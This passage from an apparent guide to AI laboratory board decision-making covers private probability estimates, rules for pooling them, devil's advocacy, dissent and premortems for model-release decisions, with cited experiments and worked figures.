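A director who alone knows a worrying fact should try to have a colleague check it before the meeting. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, no partly informed group chose the best candidate unless at least two members already supported that candidate. Seven groups are too few to establish a rule, but a fact that two directors can confirm is more likely to come up and harder to dismiss. The director should share the evidence itself and not just ask for support, because a colleague who agrees without seeing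 the evidence would start a small cascade.

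## Private estimates before discussion, and how to combine them

Open discussion favours facts that everyone already knows and opinions stated early. A board can weaken both effects by asking each director to record a judgment or probability, called a *private estimate*, before hearing the others. Once directors have heard the chair say "about 1%", they can't easily tell what they would have said on their own.

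### From first estimate to final figure

The full sequence has four steps:

1. Each director, alone, writes down a probability and the reasons for it.
2. Someone outside management collects the answers and circulates them without names.
3. The directors discuss the evidence and the meaning of the question. They don't have to agree.
4. Each director, again alone, writes a final probability, and the secretary combines the results.

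This is essentially the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), which researchers first developed for the Australian government's biosecurity decisions. The older Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation devised in the 1950s, has no live discussion. Participants see one another's anonymous figures and comments, then revise their own over several rounds. In a third method, the nominal group technique, members write, talk and write again.

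*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, recommends that a question specify the time, the place and anything else people might interpret differently. A board could ask, "Out of 1,000 releases like this one, how many would lead within a year to an attack that killed at least 100 people?" rather than "Is this model dangerous?" Each person gives the lowest plausible answer, then the highest, then a best guess. Asking for the extremes first makes people think about evidence on both sides before they settle on a number.

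The guide also recommends holding back background information until after the first round, because people anchor on any figure they see. Directors need to read about a model before they can judge it, but management can withhold its own risk estimate until the directors have submitted theirs.

On a board of five, directors will often guess who wrote which estimate. Anonymity still helps, because nobody has publicly committed to a number and everyone can change theirs without embarrassment.

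### What the trials found

*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), a review of earlier studies, found that Delphi did better than a simple statistical combination of separate estimates in twelve studies, worse in two and equally well in two. Delphi did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. The review found no consistent advantage over other structured methods.

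A later experiment found a smaller benefit. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, had 227 students in 44 groups answer ten factual questions whose answers were percentages. The four methods did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. Delphi matched face-to-face meetings on eight questions and beat them on two, while prediction markets, in which participants trade bets on the answer, did worse than meetings on three. But no student held special information and no group had a boss. Private estimates should help more on a board, where there is often both special information and a boss, though this experiment can't confirm it.

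Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested IDEA by asking 76 people, in eight groups, to predict 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the density of a destructive starfish. Of the 44 people who revised a best estimate after discussion, 36 became more accurate overall. In this second round, six of the eight group averages were more accurate than three-quarters of the individuals. The gains between rounds were modest, and 18 people dropped out before the second round.

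Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted who would be accurate. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* also reports evidence that more confident people are no more accurate on average. A board should therefore not give a director's estimate more weight just because that director sounds sure.

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) separated the effect of discussion from that of thinking twice, which the reef study couldn't do. In the experiment, 5,180 people at a live event answered eight questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions and agreed on answers, and finally everyone answered all eight again alone. Answering a second time without discussion reduced the crowd's error by less than 3%, while discussion reduced it much more.

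The average of four group answers had 49.2% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. Discussion made answers more similar within each group but more different between groups, so the groups' errors partly cancelled out. A single group's answer was no better than the average of five independent first answers, so a board that holds one discussion shouldn't expect the same gain in accuracy. A board of nine could hold three separate discussions of three people each, but if all three groups start from the same management paper, their errors may not cancel out.

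In the experiment, averaging the members' revised answers was more accurate overall than averaging the answers their groups had agreed on, although this varied by question. Directors should therefore finish by privately writing down their own estimates instead of negotiating a shared one.

### Scoring the parts before the whole

A single probability can hide a hasty overall impression. Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony designed the mediating assessments protocol to delay that impression, and described it in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (MIT Sloan Management Review). Their main example is a board considering an acquisition.

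The board first lists a few factors that matter. The staff write a chapter on each and end it with a rating of how strongly that chapter's evidence, taken alone, supports the deal. Directors go through the chapters in order, accepting or changing each rating, first individually and then together. Nobody comments on the deal as a whole until all the ratings are on display, unless someone discovers a fact that would end the deal. Directors then discuss the overall decision and vote. Unlike a vote on the conditions for a release, the ratings don't determine the result.

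For a model release, the chapters might cover dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the security of the model's files, and the laboratory's ability to withdraw the model. If a weakness in one area would be enough to rule out the release, the board should take that chapter first.

The evidence for this protocol is indirect. In 1956 Kahneman replaced Israeli army interviewers' overall impressions of recruits with separate scores on six traits. The average score predicted performance better than the impressions had. An intuitive judgment made after the scoring was also useful, and combining it with the average worked best. Many later studies found that structured job interviews predict performance better than unstructured ones. But interviewers assess many candidates whose later performance employers can measure, whereas a board may decide on a dangerous model only once. Kahneman, Lovallo and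 Sibony report no trial of the protocol. They describe only a venture capital firm that liked it and would need years to measure its effects.

For an AI laboratory, this protocol should be changed so that directors rate each chapter before seeing management's score, because they will anchor on any ratings management proposes. A board can then combine the two protocols by having directors rate the chapters privately, discuss them, and only then give a private probability of severe harm.

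### Three ways to combine the same five numbers

Suppose five directors put the chance that a release causes severe harm at 1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 20%. The median, or middle figure, is 2%. The arithmetic mean is 5.8%. A third method uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25. The geometric mean of the odds is

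$$O = \left(o_1 \times o_2 \times \cdots \times o_n\right)^{1/n}$$

Here it comes to 0.0307, which is a probability of 3.0%.

The choice of method can decide the outcome. In an earlier example, five directors would accept risks of at most 10%, 5%, 4%, 1% and 0.1%. If they all adopted a shared estimate of 2% or 3.0%, three would approve the release, but at 5.8% only one would.

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, show that the right formula for combining estimates depends on what the numbers mean and how their sources are related. The table applies this approach to the board and adds the median.

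| Rule | Result | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.0% | An extreme answer is probably careless or tactical | It ignores how extreme the other answers are, even if they are right |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.0% | Directors are reading the same evidence, and each misjudges the odds by some factor, as often up as down | One answer near zero can pull the result down |
| Arithmetic mean | 5.8% | Directors hold rival accounts of the danger, exactly one of which is right, and each is equally likely to be that one | One high answer can dominate |

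If the director at 20% had written 60%, the arithmetic mean would rise to 13.8% and the geometric mean to 4.2%, while the median would stay at 2%. If one of the directors at 1% had written 0.01%, the geometric mean would fall to 1.2%, but the arithmetic mean would hardly change. A director who writes zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the others write, so a board that uses the geometric mean should not accept estimates of zero.

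*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains that random error also tends to push an arithmetic mean, but not a median, towards 50%. This is because an estimate that should be 1%, for example, can be 10 points too high but no more than one point too low.

Tammet and colleagues simulated repeated bets based on two reports to measure the cost of combining them the wrong way. When the reports rested on separate evidence, a bettor who used the arithmetic mean had about 54% as much money after ten bets as one who combined them correctly, and a bettor who used the geometric mean of odds had about 62%. When the reports described rival accounts, the arithmetic mean was exactly right and the geometric mean cost about 1%. The geometric mean is therefore a reasonable compromise when nobody knows why forecasters differ.

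Once board members have carefully discussed their estimates, cleared up misunderstandings and shared their evidence, the remaining disagreement is often about which account of the danger is right. In that case, the arithmetic mean is the best of the three rules. The board should choose its rule before it sees the estimates, since directors could otherwise argue for whichever rule gives the answer they want.

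### When to push the average further

Sometimes the right combined estimate lies outside the range of the individual estimates. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives an example with two coins, one fair and one two-headed. Someone picks a coin at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads. Each should estimate a 2/3 chance that it is the two-headed coin. If they saw the same flip, the combined estimate is still 2/3. If they saw different flips, it is 4/5, because together they have two pieces of evidence.

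Forecasters call this adjustment *extremizing*. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes taking the geometric mean of odds and then extremizing it as a state-of-the-art method. It says the adjustment should be larger when the forecasters' information overlaps less.

Extremizing usually means moving the average away from 50%, which can badly understate the risk of a rare event. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* argues for moving it away from the base rate, which is how often such events happen. Suppose one release in 100 causes severe harm, and two directors with separate evidence each put the chance for this model at 5%. Both have found reasons for unusual concern, so the combined estimate should rise above 5%, to 21.5%. Multiplying their odds without allowing for the base rate would give 0.3%.

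If five directors share a base rate with odds *o*₀ and each has independent evidence, the correct combined odds are

$$O = o_0 \times \frac{o_1}{o_0} \times \frac{o_2}{o_0} \times \cdots \times \frac{o_5}{o_0}$$

For the board's answers of 1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 20%, this calculation gives 72% if the base rate is 1%, but only 0.4% if it is 5%. Nobody knows the base rate for a new kind of AI model that precisely, so no board should rely on this calculation when deciding whether to release one.

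Shared sources are an even stronger reason not to extremize. Suppose the base rate is 5%, and all five directors lower their estimates to 1% after reading the same reassuring paper. The combined estimate should be 1%, but the formula would count the paper five times and give about 1 in 73,000. Directors who rely on management's papers are like forecasters who saw the same flip, so they should not extremize their average.

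### Ask the outlier first

Before combining the five numbers, the board needs to know why one director wrote 20%. Suppose this director started at 2% and then learned of a failed test the others haven't heard about. If the test is sound and the others give it the same weight, their estimates rise to 11%, 11%, 20% and 39%. All three rules then give about 20%.

Or the director may have read "severe harm" to include any incident that reaches the newspapers. The director then corrects the estimate to 2%, and all three rules give about 2%. The original averages of 3.0% and 5.8% would have been poor estimates in both cases.

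Such misunderstandings happen. Two participants in the reef study improved enormously in the second round on a question about starfish, and Hemming and colleagues usually attribute improvements that large to clearing up ambiguous language.

Directors may also be thinking of different dangers. If one puts the chance of a major cyberattack at 20% and another puts the chance of a biological attack at 5%, averaging the two estimates makes no sense. The chance of at least one attack is 24% if the two are independent, and must lie between 20% and 25% whether or not they are. Tammet and colleagues derive these limits from the two probabilities alone.

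The chair can start with the anonymous written reasons and ask what evidence would support them. This gives the outlier a chance to speak without having to defend a number. An unusually low estimate deserves the same attention. A director who estimates 0.01% may know that an outside evaluator has already ruled out the main danger, or may never have considered that danger.

### Rare and unprecedented events

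Good forecasters earn their reputation on questions that resolve often, so they have no comparable record on a catastrophe that has never happened. One safe year barely helps distinguish an annual risk of 4% from one of 0.4%. It would take about 63 safe years for the evidence to favour the lower figure by ten to one.

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes the largest attempt to forecast such events, a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Half were superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting ordinary political and economic questions, and the rest were mostly specialists. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. Months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, did little to narrow the gap between the groups.

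Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but some of the tournament's questions about AI progress now have answers. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did so in July 2025. Both groups' estimates were too low, so averaging them would not have corrected the error. This is a reason not to rely on a forecaster's general record when the question is about AI capabilities. It doesn't show which group is right about extinction, because a capable system isn't necessarily dangerous.

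A board can get better feedback by dividing a rare event into steps that experiments can inform. For a biological attack, it could ask whether the model gives a novice substantial help, whether users can get past its safeguards, and whether the laboratory would fail to notice in time. Directors should estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, because the same weakness may cause several of them. If each step has a 10% chance regardless of the others, the chance of all three is 1 in 1,000, but it rises to 1 in 40 if the second and third each have a 50% chance once the earlier steps have happened.

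Christiano is one of the few directors at an AI laboratory who have published numerical estimates of risk. He puts the chance of loss of control at 4% over one year and 15% over three. He says these figures are subjective, but they give colleagues information that the phrase "a serious risk" would not. If the first year passes safely, the figures imply a risk of about 6% in each of the next two years, so he seems to expect the danger to grow, and colleagues can ask him why.

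Those figures describe the risk from accelerating AI progress generally, not from any one OpenAI release, so the Safety and Security Committee would need a separate estimate for each decision. Because the figures are public, Christiano's colleagues also know roughly where he stands before they write their own numbers, and may anchor on his.

### False precision and legal exposure

Some directors will correctly object that nobody can know whether the risk is 3% or 4%, but words like "low" conceal that uncertainty without removing it. One director may mean 1 in 10 and another 1 in 10,000. The venture capital firm that used mediating assessments found that even "strong" could be read as praise or doubt, depending on the impression the reader had already formed.

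Ranges are a better answer to the objection. A director can write "between 0.5% and 10%, with a best guess of 3%", and the board can report the result as "about 3%, with individual estimates from 1% to 20%". But ranges tend to be too narrow. In the reef study, ranges that should have contained the truth 80% of the time did so only 69% of the time in the first round. For the group averages, the figure rose to 77% after discussion.

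The legal objection is stronger. If a board records a 3% chance of severe harm, approves the release, and the harm occurs, lawyers for the victims may obtain the record and read it to a jury. Directors who fear this may understate their estimates, which would defeat the purpose of collecting them.

But a board that writes nothing down also takes a legal risk. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell after a deadly listeria outbreak, partly because the minutes showed no regular board discussion of food safety. A record that directors estimated a risk, asked for evidence and imposed safeguards could help show that they took oversight seriously.

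The board should take legal advice before it first collects estimates. It can adopt a standard form that states the question, the reasons, the uncertainty and the safeguards under consideration. It can also set a rule for how long to keep individual answers. It needs that rule before any dispute arises, because destroying records once a lawsuit is likely can harm the board more than anything in them.

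## Devil's advocates, dissenters and premortems

Private estimates reveal only disagreement that already exists. If all five directors put the risk of a release at 1%, the board can't tell whether they are right or have just read the same reassuring paper. It can test its view by appointing someone to argue against it, finding someone who really disagrees, or asking every director to imagine that the plan has failed.

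### Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry

In *devil's advocacy*, someone argues against a proposal regardless of their own view. In the version that business researchers usually test, a group splits in two. One half writes a plan and lists the assumptions behind it. The other half attacks both but offers no plan of its own. The first half then revises its plan, and the exchange continues until both halves accept the result.

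In *dialectical inquiry*, which Richard Mason proposed for corporate planning in 1969, the critics also build a complete counter-plan on the opposite of each of the original plan's main assumptions. The two halves of the group then debate, decide which assumptions to keep, and write a joint plan based on them.

A proposal to release a model to 200 vetted customers assumes that they won't share their access. A devil's advocate would look for ways the access could leak. In dialectical inquiry, a second team would assume that it leaks within a month and design a release that would still be acceptable, perhaps to ten customers who use the model under supervision. Dialectical inquiry takes longer, but it gives directors a second option, which boards seldom get from management, as the Israeli minutes showed.

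### Do appointed critics improve decisions?

David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared both methods with consensus-seeking in 1986. Groups of four business students analysed a company's situation and recommended a strategy, and judges rated the recommendations and the assumptions behind them. Groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry got higher ratings on both. Dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more fully, and were keener to keep working together.

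Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, found much the same with middle managers, except that dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy did equally well this time. Groups using any of the three methods made better decisions in less time as they gained experience, and their members reacted more favourably. A board should therefore try these methods on smaller decisions before it needs them for a release.

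Loss of acceptance matters on a board because directors may have to defend a decision together for years, but it may not be inevitable. Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, used the same design with a computerised business game and found that participants were more satisfied with structured conflict than with consensus. Their samples were tiny, with four groups of students and two groups of managers for each method. Some loss of acceptance may also be healthy, since a director who has just heard a good objection ought to feel less comfortable with the decision.

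Appointed critics seem to work partly by drawing out abilities the group already has. In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) report that groups using either devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry produced better recommendations and assumptions than their members did on average.

Charles Schwenk combined the earlier experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), it showed that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than individuals who were not. That is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about a live argument in a boardroom, because a person who weighs a critique alone doesn't have to answer it in front of colleagues.

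Not every experiment has found a benefit. *A Comparison of Three Group Decision-Making Strategies and Their Effects* reports no significant difference between the strategies in decision quality, conflict or commitment, based on 12 groups of six undergraduates. With so few groups, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect.

Researchers also disagree about which method is better. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies and concluded that experiments favour devil's advocacy, while case and field studies support dialectical inquiry. The experiments mostly used students without a leader, and the field studies used practising managers who had one. One of the experiments, Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, found that groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives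 and made better choices.

Devil's advocacy is the sensible default for a board, because it takes less work than dialectical inquiry and does at least as well in most of the experiments. Dialectical inquiry is worth the extra work when management has brought only one option, or when the whole case depends on one assumption. Chanin and Simko doubt that companies can find people willing to argue the complete opposite of a plan. They suggest that two teams each write a plan, then argue for the other team's.

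All these results depend on judges' ratings, which measure how good a plan looks to an expert, not how it would turn out. The critics' groups also followed a more methodical procedure than the consensus groups, and that alone may have helped them.

### Why a real dissenter may do more

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth argues that an assigned critic is a poor substitute for *authentic dissent*, meaning opposition from someone who believes it. Nemeth describes an experiment in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Each participant considered a compensation case and learned that two others also favoured a low award. A third person either agreed or argued for a high one. Some participants believed this dissenter was sincere, while others knew the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The researchers had written the dissenter's arguments in advance, so they were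 identical in both cases.

When participants then listed their thoughts about the case, those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly listed further support for the view they already held. In a later experiment, Nemeth and colleagues compared the quantity and quality of the solutions people came up with. The sincere dissenter again helped more than the devil's advocate, whether or not the group knew what the devil's advocate really thought.

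In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that one can't really argue with someone who is pretending. A sincere opponent may concede a point, be persuaded, or persuade others. Colleagues can dismiss even an assigned critic's best argument as part of the role.

Sincere opposition is also evidence in itself. If a director who judges correctly 75% of the time opposes a release, the odds that the release is right fall by a factor of 3. An assigned critic would oppose any proposal, so their opposition leaves the odds unchanged and only their arguments count. The role should therefore end before the ballot, so that the critic can vote on their own judgment.

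Nemeth's experiments measured the thoughts people came up with, and more ideas don't always lead to a more accurate decision. Roberto (2012) describes an experiment that did measure accuracy, in which groups tried to solve a hidden-profile mystery. Groups in which one member played devil's advocate did much better than groups without one. The experiment had no sincere dissenter for comparison, so it doesn't contradict Nemeth. The instructions may also have mattered, because the researchers told the advocate to question assumptions and probe the group's reasoning, which is more useful than opposing whatever anyone says.

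*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) provides the clearest evidence that real disagreement improves accuracy. The researchers asked groups of three students to choose one of four pilots for an airline. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and the others each had four good and six bad. But each student read only part of the information, which made the best candidate look worse than the rest. The researchers formed the groups after the students had privately named their favourites, so that some groups agreed and others disagreed.

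| Preferences before discussion | Groups that chose the best pilot |
|---|---|
| All favoured the same wrong candidate | 7% (2 of 28) |
| Members disagreed, but nobody was right | 26% (12 of 46) |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 62% (26 of 42) |
| Everyone had read everything | 100% (19 of 19) |

A dissenter helped even when wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and mentioned 71% of the available facts instead of 54%. One dissenter helped as much as a three-way split, so a board doesn't need every member to disagree.

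Stasser and Titus had found no such benefit, perhaps because many of their students didn't form the intended preferences. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues instead grouped people by their actual preferences. In their study, the benefit of a dissenter who was wrong only just reached statistical significance, and about three-quarters of groups with such a dissenter still chose badly. Students who spotted the best pilot from slanted information may also have been unusually good judges, which would exaggerate the benefit of having one in the group. The researchers also told every group that a correct answer existed, and no one can give a board that assurance.

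More intense discussion explained most of the benefit. That helps reconcile Nemeth's results with Roberto's, because an assigned critic can improve a decision by getting colleagues to bring out more facts, even without inspiring much original thought. The board should hear from a sincere opponent if it has one; otherwise, an assigned critic is better than none.

### Finding and protecting opponents

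Even when no director opposes a release, someone on the staff often does. The board secretary can ask the people who tested the model whether any of them oppose the release, and invite one or two who do to explain why to the board without executives in the room. Management shouldn't choose them, since it could pick someone whose objection is easy to answer.

Dissenters need protection, because the executives they oppose decide their pay and promotion. A board could require its own approval before the company dismisses or demotes anyone who has testified, and check a year later how their careers have gone. It could also let any director attach a minority report to management's paper and spend a fixed sum on advice for writing it. These measures are cheap, though apparently nobody has tested them on boards.

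A board can also neutralise a real dissenter by treating the dissent as a role. James Thomson, who had worked on Asia policy in the White House, described in 1968 how this happened to George Ball, a senior official in the Johnson administration who sincerely opposed the Vietnam War. Colleagues came to treat him as the house devil's advocate. Ball could speak freely, the others could feel they had heard the other side, and the policy continued. A chair can guard against this by asking, after each objection, what evidence would show the objector is right and who will look for it.

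*Groupthink theory* lists other sources of opposition that Irving Janis recommended as remedies for groupthink: separate groups that work on the same question under different leaders, outside experts who challenge the core members, and conversations with trusted associates outside the group. Most board decisions are too confidential for those conversations. A board of seven could easily split into groups of three and four for an hour, but the two groups may well make the same mistake if they have the same briefing papers.

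### Red teams that report to the board

At an AI laboratory, a *red team* is usually a group of testers who try to make a model behave harmfully. In the term's older military sense, it is a separate group that attacks the case for a decision. A board's red team would ask whether the tests support management's conclusion, what management has left out, and how an adversary or a rival would respond.

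A red team helps most if its errors are independent of the board's. Five directors who are each right 75% of the time, and who all follow a common source 30% of the time, wrongly approve 14.7% of bad actions by simple majority. If a red team catches half of all bad actions, whatever the directors think, and the board always heeds its warning, that figure falls to 7.4%. If the source misleads the red team whenever it misleads the board, the figure falls only to 11.1%. The red team should therefore see raw test results and talk to staff directly, rather than start from management's summary. It will also raise some false alarms, so the board should weigh the strength of each objection before refusing a release.

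Most of the evidence for red teams comes from people who have run them. *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* (Miller and Rosenblum, 2017) mentions an outside red team that Miller led from 2002 to 2007 to review concepts and strategies for the US military leadership. The usual objection is cost, but a small nonprofit could exchange red teams with another organisation, as long as the two don't share a funder or a founder.

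### The premortem, step by step

In a *premortem*, every member acts as a critic for an hour, so nobody has to volunteer for the role. The psychologist Gary Klein devised it after noticing that people with doubts about a project often keep quiet while others are planning it. Klein's *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) gives the basic procedure, and the National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, a summary of his earlier book, adds the timings.

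1. Everyone learns the plan.
2. The leader announces that the plan has gone ahead and has been a complete and embarrassing disaster. Nobody knows why.
3. Each person spends three minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally be too polite to mention.
4. Each person reads out one reason, and a facilitator writes it where all can see. They go round again until the lists are empty.
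5. The group deals with the two or three most worrying reasons at once and sets another meeting for the rest.
6. Every three or four months, the group rereads the list to see whether any of the problems has begun to appear.

Klein argues that people asked what might go wrong still assume the plan will work, so they think of fewer problems. Telling them to treat the failure as a fact removes that assumption. It also makes criticism polite, because anyone who explains the failure is doing what the leader asked.

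One of Klein's examples concerns software for military planners. During the premortem, a team member who had said nothing in a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one program would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers then revealed that they had already built a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it. Klein invented the method and would naturally report its successes, however, so we can't tell from such stories how often it works.

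Klein has the project manager read his or her reasons first, which signals that criticism is welcome. A board should collect everyone's written list before anyone reads aloud, so that directors can't quietly drop a reason after hearing the chief executive's.

### Where the 30% figure comes from

Many descriptions of the premortem repeat the claim that it makes people 30% better at foreseeing problems. The figure goes back to Klein's 2007 article, which reports that people become 30% better able "to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" when they imagine that the outcome has already happened. Klein took the figure from a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington.

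*The premortem*, by Collins, points out that the study compared people who imagined that an event had certainly happened with people who considered that it might happen, and that the first group gave about 30% more reasons. The study did not assess whether the reasons were correct or how good they were, so someone who lists thirteen reasons for a failure instead of ten may have added three real dangers or three absurd ones.

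### What later trials found

In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) gave 178 university students a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Each student evaluated the plan in one of five ways, including a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons alone. According to Collins, the premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as either list. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

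Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with, and the experiment had no outcome that could show whether they were. The same applies to *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020), which asked 53 students about a university's plan for dealing with a security breach. A premortem lowered confidence more than imagining that the plan had succeeded or doing an unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, doing the premortem alone or in a group made no significant difference, so directors can probably write their lists alone before the meeting.

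The best evidence that premortems find real problems comes from Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016). They had 101 experienced programme managers and engineers work in teams of four to six on a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. After training in either brainstorming or the premortem, each team had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes. A panel of senior faculty then scored the results. As Collins reports, the premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed better changes to the plan. They were also more likely to identify the rare, severe problems that planners had missed in the real case on which the exercise was based. The trial measured how well people improved a plan, but a board must also decide whether to go ahead at all.

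*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports a larger set of experiments, done with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer, in which 2,345 people answered questions about their basketball and fantasy football predictions, their health goals or their performance at anagrams. Premortems reduced overconfidence, but they also led people to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and did not make them more likely to take action to improve their results. Participants were judging their own performance alone, so a board may behave differently, but the finding suggests that listing possible causes of failure may not be enough to make a group act on them.

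EFCOG's *Best Practice #219*, based on almost eight years of use by contractors to the US Department of Energy, describes teams that identified up to 60 risks in about half a day. A board can't act on 60 risks, and a long list may hide the worst one.

Together, the trials show that premortems lower confidence and suggest that they help teams find more serious risks. None tested whether premortems make groups better at telling plans they should approve from plans they should refuse.

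### A premortem on a limited release

A board might use a premortem when deciding whether to give 200 vetted customers access to a model that is good at finding flaws in software. The facilitator, who shouldn't be an executive, asks the directors to imagine that they approved the release, a year has passed, and it has been a disaster. The directors spend a few minutes writing down what went wrong, then read out their stories.

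For every story, the facilitator asks what the laboratory could have done, to correct for the tendency to blame outside causes. For example, "a foreign government stole the model" becomes "we kept the model's files on a network that a government could enter". For each of the most serious stories, the board then sets a test to run before release and a *tripwire* (a condition that triggers a response after release), and names an owner.

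| Failure story | Test before release | Tripwire after release | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals stole a customer's login and used the model to attack hospitals | Outside testers try to get in through 20 customers' accounts | A login from an undeclared location, or ten times a customer's usual traffic | Head of security |
| Users got past the safeguards by connecting the model to their own tools | Testers make 300 attempts with such tools connected | One confirmed case of a customer doing so | Head of safeguards |
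| The evaluations understated what the model could do | An outside evaluator repeats the hardest tests with ten times the computing budget | Anyone shows the model completing an attack that it failed in testing | Head of evaluations |
| Staff noticed misuse, but the board heard of it three weeks later | Staff run a drill with an invented incident and time how long the news takes | A serious incident takes more than 24 hours to reach the directors | Board secretary |

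The minutes should give each owner's name as well as the job title, so that directors know whom to call. They should also state what happens when a tripwire goes off. If a login is stolen, the laboratory might suspend one customer. If the safeguards fail, it should suspend the whole release until the board votes to resume it, so that a split board can't leave an unsafe model in use.

Directors need to know how much they can learn from each test. If one attempt in 100 gets past the safeguards, a test of 300 attempts will find no successes only about 5% of the time, so a clean result is good evidence that the true success rate is lower. But if one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the same test will find nothing 74% of the time. A determined attacker can make far more than 1,000 attempts, so the tripwire must catch what the test misses.

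Some stories will describe harm that no tripwire could reverse, such as a customer copying the model's files. If the board can't test for such a danger or prevent it, that is a reason to change or reject the plan. After the exercise, directors should privately estimate the risk again, because a vivid story may have influenced some of them too much.

Miller and Rosenblum describe how a premortem can go wrong in government. Opponents of a plan may quote the list of possible failures as proof that it is flawed, news of the exercise may leak, and participants may weaken the plan in a futile attempt to remove every risk. For these reasons, they ran theirs quietly and kept no written record. A board that must show it took oversight seriously needs a record, but it can record the tests, tripwires and owners and leave out who told which story.

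### A second run on refusal

A premortem on a release produces only reasons against it, even if the release is sound. Psychologists have long known that people judge an event more likely after explaining how it could happen. A board that imagines only how releases could fail may therefore refuse good ones.

The size of this problem depends on how the stories change directors' judgments. Under simple majority, five independent directors with a competence of 0.75 have a wrong-go rate and a wrong-stop rate of 10.4% each. If a premortem makes every director ten percentage points less likely to approve any action, good or bad, the wrong-go rate falls to 2.7% but the wrong-stop rate rises to 23.5%. The board could get much the same trade-off by raising its quota. If the stories expose real flaws, and so make directors ten points less likely to approve bad actions but no less likely to approve good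 ones, the wrong-go rate falls to 2.7% and the wrong-stop rate stays at 10.4%.

The remedy is to run the exercise twice. In the second run, the facilitator tells directors that the board refused the release and that the refusal proved disastrous. Directors might write that criminals used a rival's model to attack hospitals whose security staff had no comparable model to find the flaws first. They might also write that the alarming test result came from a faulty test, or that the laboratory released a far more powerful model a year later without having learned how customers misuse a weaker one.

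The board can also act on these stories. An outside evaluator can repeat the alarming test. Staff can ask ten hospitals which flaws they would fix with the model and how soon. If the board refuses, it can set a date to reconsider and a tripwire for reconsidering sooner, such as a rival's release of a comparable model. One person should be responsible for that tripwire too, since nobody is likely to complain if the board forgets about its refusal.

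Imagining that the release succeeded would produce reasons why the plan might work, but directors also need to know what would be lost by refusing it. Half the directors can begin with the release and half with the refusal, then swap, so that the first run doesn't set the mood for the second. They shouldn't judge by which list is longer, because one likely story can matter more than twelve unlikely ones.

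Boards can use the same pair of premortems for other decisions. Before removing a chief executive, directors could imagine that the removal failed because staff and investors revolted, a reaction that OpenAI's board did not foresee in 2023. They could then imagine that they kept the chief executive and regretted it.

### Dangers that nobody in the room can imagine

Critics and premortems can bring out a doubt or a fact that somebody has kept quiet about, but they can't supply a fact that nobody has. In the pilot experiment, each group had all the information it needed, and the best candidate was on everyone's list. But a board may face a danger that its papers don't mention and that none of its members would think to look for.

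If five directors each have an independent 20% chance of thinking of a given flaw, there is a 67% chance that at least one will raise it. Suppose instead that half of all flaws are invisible to the whole board, because its members trained in the same field and trust the same tests, and that each director has an independent 40% chance of thinking of any other flaw. Each director still thinks of 20% of flaws on average, but the chance that anyone raises a given flaw falls to 46%. Adding directors with the same blind spots cannot bring that chance above 50%.

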